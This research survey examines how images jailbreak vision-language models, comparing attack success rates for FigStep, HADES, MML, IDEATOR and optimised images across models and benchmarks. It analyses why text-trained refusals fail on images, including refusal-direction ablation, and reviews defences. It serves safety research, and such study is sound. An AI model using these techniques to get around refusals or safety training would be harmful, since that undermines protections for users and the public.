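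The harmful picture then added 12 to 27 points to the ASR, far more than in MM-SafetyBench. Refining the pictures likely contributed, because the ASR rose with the number of rounds. The picture also gave models that read poorly another clue to the missing keyword. The optimised image added a further 12 points on LLaVA-1.5 and 18 on the Llama-based LLaVA. Li and colleagues couldn't build one against Gemini or GPT-4V because they had no access to those models' gradients.

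Li and colleagues expected HADES to become more effective as models got better at reading text, but this has not held for OpenAI's models. GPT-4V read text well and was still the most resistant model in Li and colleagues' tests. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreak Large Vision-Language Models Through Multi-Modal Linkage*, later measured an attack success rate of only 4% for HADES on GPT-4o, though with a different judge.

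Li and colleagues also ran a control experiment for HADES in which they typed the full instruction. Attaching a blank image raised LLaVA-1.5's ASR from 26% to 54%, and attaching a harmful photograph raised it to 68%. On these figures, much of the effect came from having any image at all. But Liu and colleagues found that with an unrelated photograph, LLaVA-1.5 answered only 5% of questions about illegal activity and 2% of those about hate speech, about the same as with no image. The two teams used different questions, images and judges, so it isn't clear how much an irrelevant image weakens refusals.

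### A larger test set with much lower scores

*JailBreakV* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduced JailBreakV-28K, a VLM benchmark of 28,000 test cases built from 2,000 harmful requests under 16 safety policies. In 20,000 of the cases, the jailbreak is in the text and the image plays little part. These cases pair each of 5,000 text jailbreaks separately with a blank image, random noise, an ordinary photograph and a generated picture. The other 8,000 cases use FigStep and the three kinds of image from MM-SafetyBench.

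The text jailbreaks had an average ASR of 50.5% across ten open models, and the choice of image made little difference. No image attack exceeded 30% on any model. Luo and colleagues conclude that text attacks are more effective, but the comparison favours text because they chose the 5,000 text jailbreaks, out of almost 90,000, that had worked on the most language models. They describe no such selection for the image attacks.

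FigStep's ASR was only 5% to 22% in this test. On LLaVA-1.5 13B it was 15.5%, compared with 88.2% in Gong and colleagues' test. The number of attempts can't explain most of this gap, since they reached 82% with one attempt on a subset. Luo and colleagues used different requests and had Llama Guard, an automated classifier, judge the answers. The exact cause is unclear, but changing the test set and judge moved the result for the same attack on the same model by more than 70 points.

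### Disguised text and automated attacks

By late 2024, plain typographic images worked much more often on some leading models than on others. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that FigStep's attack success rate on SafeBench was 92.6% for Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max, 33.0% for GPT-4o and 16.6% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They attributed the low rates partly to how openly the images displayed harmful content.

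The Multi-Modal Linkage (MML) attack disguises the written request in the image. The typed prompt helps the model recover the request and places the task in a fictional story. MML's best variant reached success rates of 97.8% on GPT-4o and 69.4% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The abstract reports 99.4% for GPT-4o on SafeBench, but every figure for that test in the main results table is lower. The story contributed significantly to the attack's success, so the disguised image explains only part of it. The typed prompt also does far more than FigStep's neutral request. Still, the results suggest that GPT-4o's resistance to FigStep depended on the harmful words being easy to see.

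These attacks all follow a fixed recipe. In *IDEATOR*, Wang, Li and colleagues automated the search for new attacks. A VLM acting as the attacker writes a prompt and an image description, an image generator produces the image, and the target model answers. The attacker then uses the answer to make another attempt. The resulting prompt-image pairs may use role play and suggestive scenes as well as written requests, so they are more varied than typographic images.

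On 100 requests from AdvBench, IDEATOR jailbroke MiniGPT-4 94% of the time, compared with 35% for the requests without an attack and 66% for MM-SafetyBench's method. People judged whether the answers were relevant and actionable. IDEATOR's rate is partly due to repeated attempts, since it could make up to 21 per request, though it needed only about five on average.

The results on other models are more impressive. Pairs built against MiniGPT-4 succeeded on 82% of requests with a Llama-based LLaVA, compared with 7% without an attack. They succeeded on 88% with InstructBLIP and 75% with Chameleon, a Meta model with a different architecture. Wang, Li and colleagues used the method, with Gemini as a stronger attacker, to build a test set of 3,654 pairs. The harder part of the set had an ASR of 46.3% on GPT-4o and 19.7% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

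### Compared with optimised images

Images with readable content are much quicker to make than optimised ones. Gong and colleagues needed 52 seconds to reword 50 questions with GPT-4 and about one second to produce the images. They could also use the images on closed models.

Gong and colleagues compared the two families on MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2 Chat, using 150 questions that had never succeeded when typed. FigStep's ASR was 82% for illegal activity, 38% for hate speech and 86% for malware. The optimised image of Qi and colleagues scored 30%, 6% and 10%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because that image was optimised on a general set of hateful sentences, not for these questions. FigStep was also less sensitive to noise. Heavy random noise left its ASR unchanged on LLaVA and lowered it by four to six points on the other two models.

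The weakness of readable images is that a person or a text-recognition filter can read them too. Gong and colleagues also hid FigStep's text in a noise image, using the feature-matching method of Shayegani and colleagues. This attack had success rates of 80%, 38% and 80% on the same three topics, almost the same as with visible text. The hidden text evidently accounted for most of the attack's success. But this version again requires access to the encoder, so it loses the main advantage of a typographic image.

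Developers can also produce readable attacks in bulk for training. Li and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 2,286 examples, a mix of refusals of harmful images and helpful answers to harmless requests. They built the harmful examples from half of the HADES data and tested the model on the other half, where the ASR of the full attack fell from 89.5% to 5.1%. The model's score on LLaVA-Bench, a test of general ability, also fell, from 63.4 to 57.9, though Li and colleagues don't consider this drop significant.

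This was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so preference optimisation isn't the only way to teach a model to refuse such images. However, the test images came from the same attack as the training images, so they may not show how the model would handle a new one. *Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models via Inference-Time Self-Reflective Memory* (2026) reports that recent defences bring ASR close to zero on *MM-SafetyBench*, an older test set, which makes it much less useful for comparing them.

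Readable images are also better than optimised ones for testing whether safety training has improved, because they don't depend on a particular model's weights. If a model that reads images well no longer answers the request, and no filter has intervened, the model has probably learnt to refuse.

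## Why refusals learnt from text did not cover images

Early VLMs answered many harmful requests when they appeared in an image, even though they refused the same requests as typed text. This gap has three main explanations. Safety training may have covered too few kinds of input (mismatched generalisation). Adding an image may move the model's internal state away from the region where it refuses. Or training on images may have weakened refusals that the language model already had.

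The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Developers could address mismatched generalisation by adding image examples to safety training, and a displaced internal state by correcting it. If visual training weakened the refusals, developers could restore them in the language model, in principle with text alone.

### Mismatched generalisation

A model learns its abilities from a much wider range of data than its refusals. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, argued that it will therefore understand some inputs on which it never learnt to refuse. They tested this with typed requests in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to one of 32 harmful requests in plain English, and to 11 when the requests and answers were in Base64. Its greater capability made it more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave only one harmful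 answer under the same attack because it couldn't make sense of 29 of the requests.

Images fit the same pattern, since early VLMs had learnt to describe images but had no reported training on refusing harmful ones. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a survey of jailbreaks, applies this explanation to multimodal models in general. The explanation would account for attacks' low success rates on models that read images badly, and for the large improvement in LLaVA-1.5 when Li and colleagues fine-tuned it to refuse HADES images.

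If the explanation is right, safety training on images should stop attacks that resemble the training examples but may miss others. Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, showed a similar pattern with text. It had apparently been trained against harmful role play, and it refused every role-play attack that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt tried, even when the request was harmless. Yet for each of the 32 harmful requests they tested, at least one other attack worked. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) adds that attacks that fail separately can succeed when combined, because the combination is less like anything in the safety training.

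In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusals carry over from text to images by giving six recent models the same requests in an invented code, both as text and as an image. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the coded text succeeded for 10.7% of requests and the coded image for 40.9%, with five attempts at each. On the other five models, the success rates for text and image differed by less than nine percentage points, and text did slightly better on two of them. Azulay and colleagues conclude that safety training on text doesn't automatically generalise to images. The Claude result supports this, but the gap varies by model, and outsiders don't know how much of each model's safety training used images.

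Mismatched generalisation explains attacks with readable images better than attacks with optimised ones. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt also described competing objectives, a weakness in which an attack sets a model's training to follow instructions and continue text against its training to refuse. Telling GPT-4 to begin with an agreeable phrase raised the number of harmful answers from one to seven out of 32. Images optimised to produce an agreeable opening create the same conflict, and might still do so after safety training on ordinary images.

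### Refusal as a direction

The second explanation concerns the model's internal state. At each layer, a language model represents what it has processed so far as a list of several thousand numbers, which one can think of as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, took a model's average state on harmful requests and subtracted its average state on harmless ones:

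r = mean state (harmful requests) − mean state (harmless requests)

The result is the refusal direction. Moving the state along it makes a refusal more likely, and removing it makes one less likely. To remove it, they replaced each state h with

h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. If the state had only two coordinates, (3, 4), and r̂ pointed along the first, the new state would be (0, 4). Chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions largely lost the ability to refuse after this change. Adding r to the state made them refuse harmless requests.

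Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate directions for different kinds of refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), found that a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately. A jailbreak can therefore suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. A model that answers a harmful image request may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm and answered anyway.

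### Evidence that images make requests look safe

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, argue that the model fails to recognise the harm. They studied LLaVA-1.5 7B and MiniGPT-4, and made a text version of each image request by replacing the image with a caption. They then trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, to tell safe requests from unsafe ones using only the model's internal state. The probes were right about 90% of the time for text but only about 65% for requests with images. Probes trained on text labelled about 70% of the unsafe requests with images as safe.

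They also compared how the internal state shifts from a caption to the corresponding image with how it shifts from unsafe to safe text requests. The cosine similarity between the two shifts (1 means the same direction, 0 means at right angles) was above 0.7 for image requests that jailbroke the model and below 0.2 for those that failed. Even blank images moved the state somewhat towards "safe".

Their correction, ShiftDC, subtracts the part of the image's shift that points towards "safe" and keeps the rest so the model can still use the image. In the eight plainly harmful scenarios of MM-SafetyBench, it cut LLaVA-1.5 7B's average ASR from 53% to 10% for images with both a picture and the written phrase. The ASR for typed questions without an image was 22%, so the correction did more than cancel the image's effect. On FigStep, it cut the ASR from 62.4% to 8.5%. These figures count any answer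 without a stock refusal phrase as a success for the attacker.

### Evidence that images suppress the refusal

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, think that the model does recognise the harm. They object that earlier studies moved the harmful part of the request into the image, which also changed the typed wording. A model might answer because of the new wording, or because it doesn't recognise that a picture is meant to represent fraud. So they left the harmful request in the typed text and added an image. LLaVA-1.5 7B still gave harmful answers to 74% to 85% of HADES requests, depending on the kind of image.

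Wei, Li and colleagues used probes that, in the middle and later layers, almost perfectly separated harmless requests, harmful requests the model refused and harmful requests it answered. If the model had mistaken the harmful requests it answered for harmless ones, the probes should have confused those two groups. The researchers also found safety warnings in many of the harmful answers.

Neither finding is strong evidence. The harmless requests came from LLaVA's training data and the harmful ones from HADES and MM-SafetyBench, so the probes may have learnt to recognise the style of each dataset.

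The typed text also still contained the harmful words, which a probe could pick up. The evidence from warnings is weak because the list of warning phrases includes "please note that", which can appear in any helpful answer. Both teams' probes may also have found information that the model doesn't use. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) cites work in which directions found by probes had no causal effect on refusal.

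Changing the internal state directly gives stronger evidence. Wei, Li and colleagues defined a jailbreak direction d, which points from the average state on refused harmful requests to the average state on answered ones. They then measured how far an image moves the state along it:

s = (h with image − h without image) · d

Their correction subtracts the component s·d from the state when it makes up a large enough part of the image's total shift. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on LLaVA-1.5 7B for images that contain both a picture and written text.

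| Change to the internal state | HADES | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 81.4% |
| Half of the jailbreak shift removed | 46.2% | 52.5% |
| All of the jailbreak shift removed | 12.4% | 11.7% |
| Equally large change in a random direction | 84.2% | 81.7% |

Conversely, pushing the state along the jailbreak direction turned 68% to 80% of refused requests into jailbreaks, depending on the strength of the push, while pushing it in a random direction did so for at most 1.6%. The correction hardly affected the model's scores on tests of general ability.

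These experiments are good evidence that the image's shift along this direction causes the model to answer. They don't show whether the model recognised the harm, because the direction was defined by whether the model refused. The correction was less effective on LLaVA when the harmful content was only in the image, lowering the ASR on HADES from 67.0% to 35.3%. Perhaps LLaVA sometimes misses harm in an image and sometimes recognises it without refusing. But in the same test, the ASR fell to 9.2% on ShareGPT4V and 3.6% on InternVL-Chat, two other open VLMs, so the weaker effect may be specific to LLaVA.

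*A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested corrections of this kind more widely. The effect depended on the particular direction in 13 of 15 test conditions, or 11 after adjustment for the number of tests. Telling the models to ignore the image raised the refusal rate to only 14%, or 22% with more emphatic wording. The instruction also moved the models' internal state further from its text-only position, so it cannot replace the correction.

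### Refusals lost in visual training

The third explanation is that visual training weakened the language model's refusals. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, tested this by giving the same text-only requests to several language models and to the VLMs built from them. They used AdvBench, with and without an added instruction to begin by agreeing, and the unsafe questions from XSTest, which tests whether models refuse the right requests. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no stock refusal phrase.

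| Language model → VLM | AdvBench | AdvBench, told to agree | XSTest, unsafe questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B → LLaVA-1.5 7B | 3.3% → 6.5% | 69.4% → 78.3% | 9.5% → 26.5% |
| Vicuna 1.5 13B → LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0.4% → 2.1% | 49.8% → 74.2% | 5.5% → 10.0% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat → MiniGPT-v2 | 0.0% → 19.0% | 7.5% → 22.5% | 3.0% → 16.5% |

Every rate rose, and the VLMs also answered more of the harmless XSTest questions that sound dangerous. LLaVA-1.5 7B went from answering 74% of them to 91%. Visual training seems to have made the models more compliant in general, which reduced mistaken refusals along with justified ones.

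Llama Guard flagged 247 examples in LLaVA's training data as harmful, including sexual material and jailbreak prompts. Retraining LLaVA-1.5 7B without them lowered its AdvBench rate only from 6.5% to 5.8%, still above Vicuna's 3.3%. When prompts included the instruction to agree, retraining lowered the 13B model's rate from 74.2% to 63.5%, still above Vicuna's 49.8%. So training on the apparently harmless visual data also weakened refusals.

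But this loss of safety is too small to explain most of the success of image attacks. Visual training raised LLaVA's attack success rate on plain AdvBench requests by two or three percentage points, whereas adding an image to a harmful request can raise it by tens of points in the same model. Zou and colleagues cite two studies that found little loss of safety in the language models inside VLMs. MiniGPT-4 is stronger evidence, because its developers left its language model unchanged and images still jailbroke it.

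Correcting LLaVA's internal state restored most of its refusals without changing any weights, so the ability to refuse must largely have survived visual training. If erosion of that ability were the main cause, restoring refusals of typed requests should also fix the image attacks. Zong and colleagues' training set, VLGuard, includes harmful images, so its success doesn't show whether the cause was erosion or mismatched generalisation, in which refusals learnt from text fail to extend to images.

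### How far the explanations compete

Mismatched generalisation and displaced states are harder to tell apart, and they may describe the same failure. In Li and colleagues' control experiment, even a blank image made LLaVA-1.5 answer more of the harmful requests typed in full. The image contained no harm to recognise, so a failure to recognise harm in pictures can't explain this result. But if safety training had included no images, the model would never have learnt to refuse from the internal states that images produce. Images would then weaken refusals by displacing the model's internal states to ones its safety training hadn't covered.

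The two explanations still suggest different fixes, and both kinds work to some extent on older models. It isn't clear whether safety training on images prevents the shift or teaches the model to refuse despite it. Measuring the shift in one model before and after such training would help answer this.

Newer models need much less correction. Wei, Li and colleagues tested three generations of Alibaba's open models on the same HADES requests with images. Without correction, the attack success rate was 14.9% for Qwen2-VL 7B, 11.1% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 2.4% for Qwen3-VL 8B, compared with 84.9% for LLaVA-1.5 7B. The correction lowered Qwen3-VL's rate only slightly, to 0.9%. The models' own training must account for most of this resistance, but we can't tell from these results whether it came from image examples or from stronger refusals of text, because the harmful request was always in the typed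 prompt.

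## How current models respond to the older attacks

In papers from 2026, Rashid and Dasu tested older single-image attacks on four recent models, and Azulay and colleagues tested such attacks on six. Both papers mainly present new attacks and use the older ones for comparison. Researchers have little reason to make a comparison attack work as well as possible, so the reported success rates for the older attacks may be too low.

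### Plain images, one attempt each

Rashid and Dasu chose two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two with public weights, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 30B and Meta's Llama-4-Scout. All four came out between April and December 2025. Each model received one intact image with a typed query and gave one answer. The images came from three sets:

- JailbreakV has 1,000 cases from Luo and colleagues' JailbreakV-28K, spread over its 16 categories in the original proportions. Each case is a generated picture with a caption underneath, and usually only the caption is harmful.
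- Forbidden Recipe has 75 real photographs of explosives, illegal drugs, weapons and banned tools, all with the same typed request for instructions to make the object.
- Reddit-NSFW has 300 explicit or violent photographs, for which the attacker wants a toxic caption.

The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) of these plain images, with no disguise or optimisation.

| Model | JailbreakV | Forbidden Recipe | Reddit-NSFW |
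|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.8% | 9.3% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.6% | 14.6% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 15.5% | 13.3% | 15.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 17.8% | 15.3% | 14.0% |

GPT-5.2 has the lowest attack success rate on every set. The two closed models do much better than the open ones only on Reddit-NSFW, and that gap may partly reflect developers' policies. If a developer lets its model describe explicit photographs, the judge will count those descriptions as successful attacks.

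Forbidden Recipe is too small to rank the models. GPT-5.2's 9.3% is 7 answers out of 75, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 5% to 18%. That range includes the other three models' results. (One of these, 15.3%, isn't a possible share of 75 single answers, so it may contain a small error.)

The judge's mistakes also matter at this level. If it always caught 92.1% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 8.9% of harmless ones, as in the human check, the real success rate would be

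(ASR − 8.9%) / (92.1% − 8.9%)

This correction lowers Llama-4-Scout's rate on JailbreakV from 17.8% to about 11%, and GPT-5.2's from 8.8% to roughly zero. But it also puts GPT-5.2's 3.0% rate on Reddit-NSFW below zero, so the judge must have raised fewer false alarms on that set. GPT-5.2's real rate on JailbreakV is probably between zero and 8.8%.

### Attacks that disguise or optimise the image

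Rashid and Dasu also ran three stronger single-image attacks. Multi-Modal Linkage (MML) disguises the written request and needs no access to the model's internals. The other two are Jailbreak in Pieces, a feature-matching attack by Shayegani and colleagues, and the joint image-text attack by Wang, Ji and colleagues. Both need gradients, so Rashid and Dasu ran them with white-box access on the two open models. The ranges below cover the data sets used for each attack. Rashid and Dasu did not use Reddit-NSFW for MML or the joint attack, which both start from a written harmful request.

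| Attack | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL 30B | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MML | 11.2–16.0% | 14.4–22.7% | 18.5–30.6% | 24.9–38.6% |
| Jailbreak in Pieces | not tested | not tested | 24.0–28.3% | 33.3–33.6% |
| Joint image and text | not tested | not tested | 29.3–31.7% | 38.7–40.0% |

On JailbreakV, MML did only 1 to 7 percentage points better than the plain image. On Forbidden Recipe it did 7 to 23 points better, but there the attack also replaced a photograph of the object with its name in disguised writing. The name may have been easier for the models to act on than the photograph, so the disguise may not account for the whole gain.

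The white-box results are the most useful for working out why attacks now fail, because the attacker optimised each image on the target model, so poor transfer between models can't explain the failures. In 2023, Jailbreak in Pieces reached 87% on LLaVA, and the joint attack later reached 96% on MiniGPT-4. In Rashid and Dasu's tests, they reached at most 34% and 40%. Some of the difference must come from the requests and the judge, and Rashid and Dasu may also have run the attacks less effectively than their inventors did. Any remaining drop must come from the models.

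Jailbreak in Pieces succeeded about twice as often as the plain harmful images did on the same models and data sets. On Reddit-NSFW, for example, its success rate against Llama-4-Scout was 33.6%, compared with 14.0% for the plain images. This is surprising, because a hidden picture should work no better than the same picture shown openly. Perhaps the hidden version is an imperfect match that keeps enough of the picture for the model to answer the question but loses some of the cues that lead it to refuse. The attack also imitated a picture with harmful words on it, which may have helped where the plain image had no words.

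### Whether "robust" is the right word

Rashid and Dasu describe all four models as robust to single-image attacks, even in the white-box results. That description makes sense in comparison with their own new attack, which reached 70.6% on Llama-4-Scout. It also fits GPT-5.2's response to plain images.

Llama-4-Scout and Qwen3-VL are hard to call robust to MML on Forbidden Recipe. With one attempt per request and no access to the weights, an attacker obtained harmful answers to 38.6% of the requests from Llama-4-Scout, or about 36% after correcting for the judge's errors. The rate for Qwen3-VL was 30.6%. The requests were for instructions to make things like explosives and illegal drugs, so even a few harmful answers could do damage.

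In these tests, the closed models usually resisted harmful images. The open models resisted plain images but failed on roughly 20 to 40% of requests when the attacker put in more effort.

### Five older attacks on six models

Azulay and colleagues tested a wider range of models on requests from HarmBench. They ran FigStep, HADES and the three kinds of image from MM-SafetyBench, and counted an attack as successful if any of five attempts produced a fully compliant answer. Each cell in the table gives the ASR for one attempt, then for five.

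| Attack | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3-VL 235B | Qwen3-VL 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written key phrase | 3.8 / 5.7% | 4.4 / 5.0% | 11.9 / 11.9% | 5.0 / 5.0% | 24.5 / 33.3% | 32.7 / 37.7% |
| Generated picture | 6.3 / 10.8% | 7.6 / 7.6% | 22.2 / 22.2% | 6.3 / 6.3% | 32.9 / 48.7% | 41.1 / 56.3% |
| Picture and phrase | 3.4 / 6.1% | 6.8 / 6.8% | 20.3 / 20.3% | 11.5 / 11.5% | 29.1 / 44.6% | 45.3 / 60.8% |
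| HADES | 1.0 / 2.0% | 11.0 / 13.1% | 9.0 / 12.0% | 6.0 / 9.0% | 8.0 / 11.0% | 25.0 / 32.0% |
| FigStep | 3.0 / 3.8% | 4.0 / 10.1% | 10.1 / 10.1% | 33.0 / 45.9% | 37.0 / 49.1% | 11.3 / 11.3% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted every attack fairly well. Even with five attempts, no attack succeeded on more than 10.8% of requests to GPT-5.2 or 13.1% to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Qwen models were far more vulnerable. Images that combined a picture with the key phrase succeeded on 60.8% of requests to the 32B model.

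Four of the attacks succeeded on at most 11.5% of requests to Claude Haiku 4.5, but FigStep succeeded on 45.9%. The model evidently doesn't have a general problem with harmful words in images, because writing the key phrase in the image succeeded on only 5.0%. FigStep instead presents the whole request as a list to complete. Gong and colleagues found in 2023 that this format mattered a great deal, and it may still get past refusals that work well against other images.

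The 32B Qwen model did much better than the 235B model on FigStep, with an ASR of 11.3% against 49.1%, but worse on the other four attacks. The smaller model may have refused FigStep prompts more often or misunderstood the task more often, and the ASR doesn't distinguish the two. Either way, a model's result on one older attack doesn't reliably predict its result on another.

Generated pictures were more effective than written phrases on all six models, although the gap was small for Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Liu and colleagues had found that written phrases worked far better on LLaVA-1.5. The figures fit two explanations. Current models may recognise things in pictures that LLaVA-1.5 couldn't, which would let them work out the harmful request from a picture alone. Developers may also have concentrated their safety training on images of text, which are easy to produce and had become the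 best-known attack.

### How much repeated attempts help

An attacker who fails once can try again, and the table shows how much this helps. Take the images with a picture and a phrase on GPT-5.2. A single attempt succeeded on 3.4% of requests. If every request had the same 3.4% chance each time, and the attempts were independent, five attempts would succeed on

1 − (1 − 0.034)^5 ≈ 16%

of requests. The actual figure was 6.1%. Both percentages fit a set of 148 requests, with 5 successes after one attempt and 9 after five, compared with the 23 or so that independence would predict.

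The failures must therefore cluster on certain requests. Suppose GPT-5.2 complied on 55% of attempts for 6.2% of the requests and never complied with the rest. One attempt would then succeed on 3.4% of requests and five attempts on 6.1%, which matches the observed rates. A real model's compliance rates are unlikely to split this neatly into two groups, but the example shows why the formula can be so inaccurate.

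Five successes are too few to prove much, but the same pattern is clearer on Qwen3-VL 32B, where one attempt with these images succeeded on 45.3% of requests. If the attempts were independent, five tries would succeed on 95% of requests, but they succeeded on 60.8%. Sending the same kind of image again helps with some requests, but all five attempts failed on over a third of requests.

Some of the figures for five attempts may be too low, because 10 of the table's 30 cells show identical rates for one and five attempts. On Gemini 3 Flash, for example, the generated pictures succeeded on 22.2% of requests in both cases. Perhaps Azulay and colleagues sampled these answers with little or no randomness, or scored only one answer per request. The problem doesn't seem to affect GPT-5.2, the most resistant model, because its rates increased with more attempts in all five of its cells.

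In the FigStep row, four of the single-attempt rates are whole percentages, which suggests a set of 100 requests, but the rates for five attempts fit a set of 159. Part of the rise from 33.0% to 45.9% on Claude Haiku 4.5 could therefore come from the larger set of requests.

### Why the two studies differ

GPT-5.2 is the only model tested in both studies, and its results were broadly similar. The most comparable attacks are Rashid and Dasu's captioned JailbreakV pictures, which succeeded in 8.8% of single attempts, and Azulay and colleagues' images containing a picture and a phrase, which succeeded in 3.4%.

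Reported results for Qwen3-VL differ. The same two kinds of image succeeded on 15.5% of requests with the 30B model and 45.3% with the 32B model. Both figures are for one attempt, so best-of-five scoring doesn't explain the difference.

A more lenient judge also seems unlikely. Azulay and colleagues had three language models score each answer from 0 for a refusal to 3 for clear, useful and actionable help. Only a 3 counted as a success, and if no score had a majority, the lowest one counted. The judges were unanimous on 84.3% of 3,975 answers. Of the 624 disagreements, only 24 were between refusal and full compliance. The most common, at 221, were between compliance and misunderstanding, so the judges most often had trouble deciding whether an answer was on topic.

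This scoring looks stricter than Rashid and Dasu's, whose single judge only had to decide whether an answer meaningfully served the harmful intent, so if anything it should have produced lower rates. But the judges in Azulay and colleagues' study rated how well an answer carried out the requested task, and some HarmBench tasks are fairly mild. In one published example from their new attacks, GPT-5.2 listed well-known software for collecting email addresses from websites, and all three judges scored the list as full compliance. A model may reasonably answer such a request even if it refuses to explain how to make a bomb.

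The different requests and the differences between the two Qwen models therefore likely contributed to the disagreement. Neither study ran the other's requests on its own models, so the effect of the requests alone is unknown.

### OpenAI's tests with images

OpenAI publishes image test results in system cards, which describe a new model's safety testing. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test that combines text and an image into a request that OpenAI's policies disallow, then measures how often the model avoids unsafe output. Refusals pass, as do harmless answers that miss the point. GPT-5's reasoning model did slightly better than its predecessor, o3, and GPT-5's faster model did as well as or slightly better than GPT-4o.

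OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives results for five model versions, which the table converts to the share of unsafe outputs. "Thinking" models reason before answering, and "Instant" models usually answer directly.

| Kind of request | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5 Instant, August | GPT-5 Instant, October | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
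| Hate | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Extremism | 0.9% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| Illicit activity | 0.6% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Attack planning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Self-harm | 2.4% | 6.4% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Erotic content | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

OpenAI considers the GPT-5.1 models generally on par with their predecessors but acknowledges that GPT-5.1 Thinking got worse on self-harm requests with images. The Instant models also got worse in this category with each version, from 1.7% to 2.5% to 4.0%. Without the number of test requests, it's hard to tell how much of this is chance.

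The cause may have little to do with images. GPT-5.1 Thinking's share of unsafe answers to requests for self-harm instructions also rose on a separate set of difficult conversations, from 2.1% to 5.0%. Newer models aren't always safer in every category, even when the same company runs the same test each time.

These rates are far below those in the independent studies, mainly because the test seems to use ordinary disallowed requests without a jailbreak. For example, the August version of GPT-5 Instant produced unsafe output for at most 1.8% of requests in any image category, but for 31.7% of text requests with a known jailbreak added. GPT-4o scored about as well as GPT-5's faster model on the image test, although FigStep had succeeded on a third or more of requests to an earlier version of GPT-4o. A good score on OpenAI's test shows that a model usually handles openly harmful image requests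 safely, but it is weak evidence about how the model would handle an attack.

OpenAI also changed how it trained GPT-5 to handle harmful requests, which affects how researchers should score the model. It had previously trained its models either to help fully or to refuse outright, but it trained GPT-5 on "safe-completions", which means giving as much help as the safety policy allows. A GPT-5 model may therefore respond to a harmful image with general information and leave out the dangerous details. Several earlier studies of open models counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, a method that would wrongly count such a response as a jailbreak. Rashid and Dasu's judge would mark it as safe, and it would not count as full compliance on Azulay and colleagues' scale.

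OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests taken from real use and from people trying to break the model. It also reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests. These claims are about requests in general, so they don't establish how Astra handles harmful images. The newest model in the two independent studies is GPT-5.5, from April 2026.

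### How far success rates have fallen

Old and new results for the same attack suggest that success rates have fallen sharply, with one exception. The earlier figures in this table come from papers published in 2024. The later figure for MML comes from Rashid and Dasu, and the other later figures come from Azulay and colleagues, who used five attempts.

| Attack | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
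| MML | GPT-4o: 97.8% | GPT-5.2: 11.2–16.0% |
| FigStep | GPT-4o: 33.0% | GPT-5.2: 3.8% |
| FigStep | Qwen-VL-Max: 92.6% | Qwen3-VL 235B: 49.1% |
| FigStep | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 16.6% | Claude Haiku 4.5: 45.9% |
| HADES | Gemini Pro Vision: 71.6% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 13.1% |

Claude is the exception, with Haiku 4.5 doing worse than the older 3.5 Sonnet. Haiku 4.5 belongs to Anthropic's line of smaller models, so it isn't a direct successor, but the result shows that a recent model from a leading developer can still fail often against a 2023 attack.

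None of these comparisons uses the same requests and judge for both models, which can be misleading, as results on JailbreakV-28K show. When Luo and colleagues tested the dataset in 2024, no image attack succeeded more than 30% of the time on any model. Rashid and Dasu took their captioned pictures from the same dataset and measured success rates of 17.8% on Llama-4-Scout and 15.5% on Qwen3-VL. These figures alone show little improvement, but the newer models may still be more resistant, because Luo and colleagues used a different judge and some older models probably scored low because they misread the images. A rate of 15% on this dataset can't by itself show that a model is more resistant than its predecessors.

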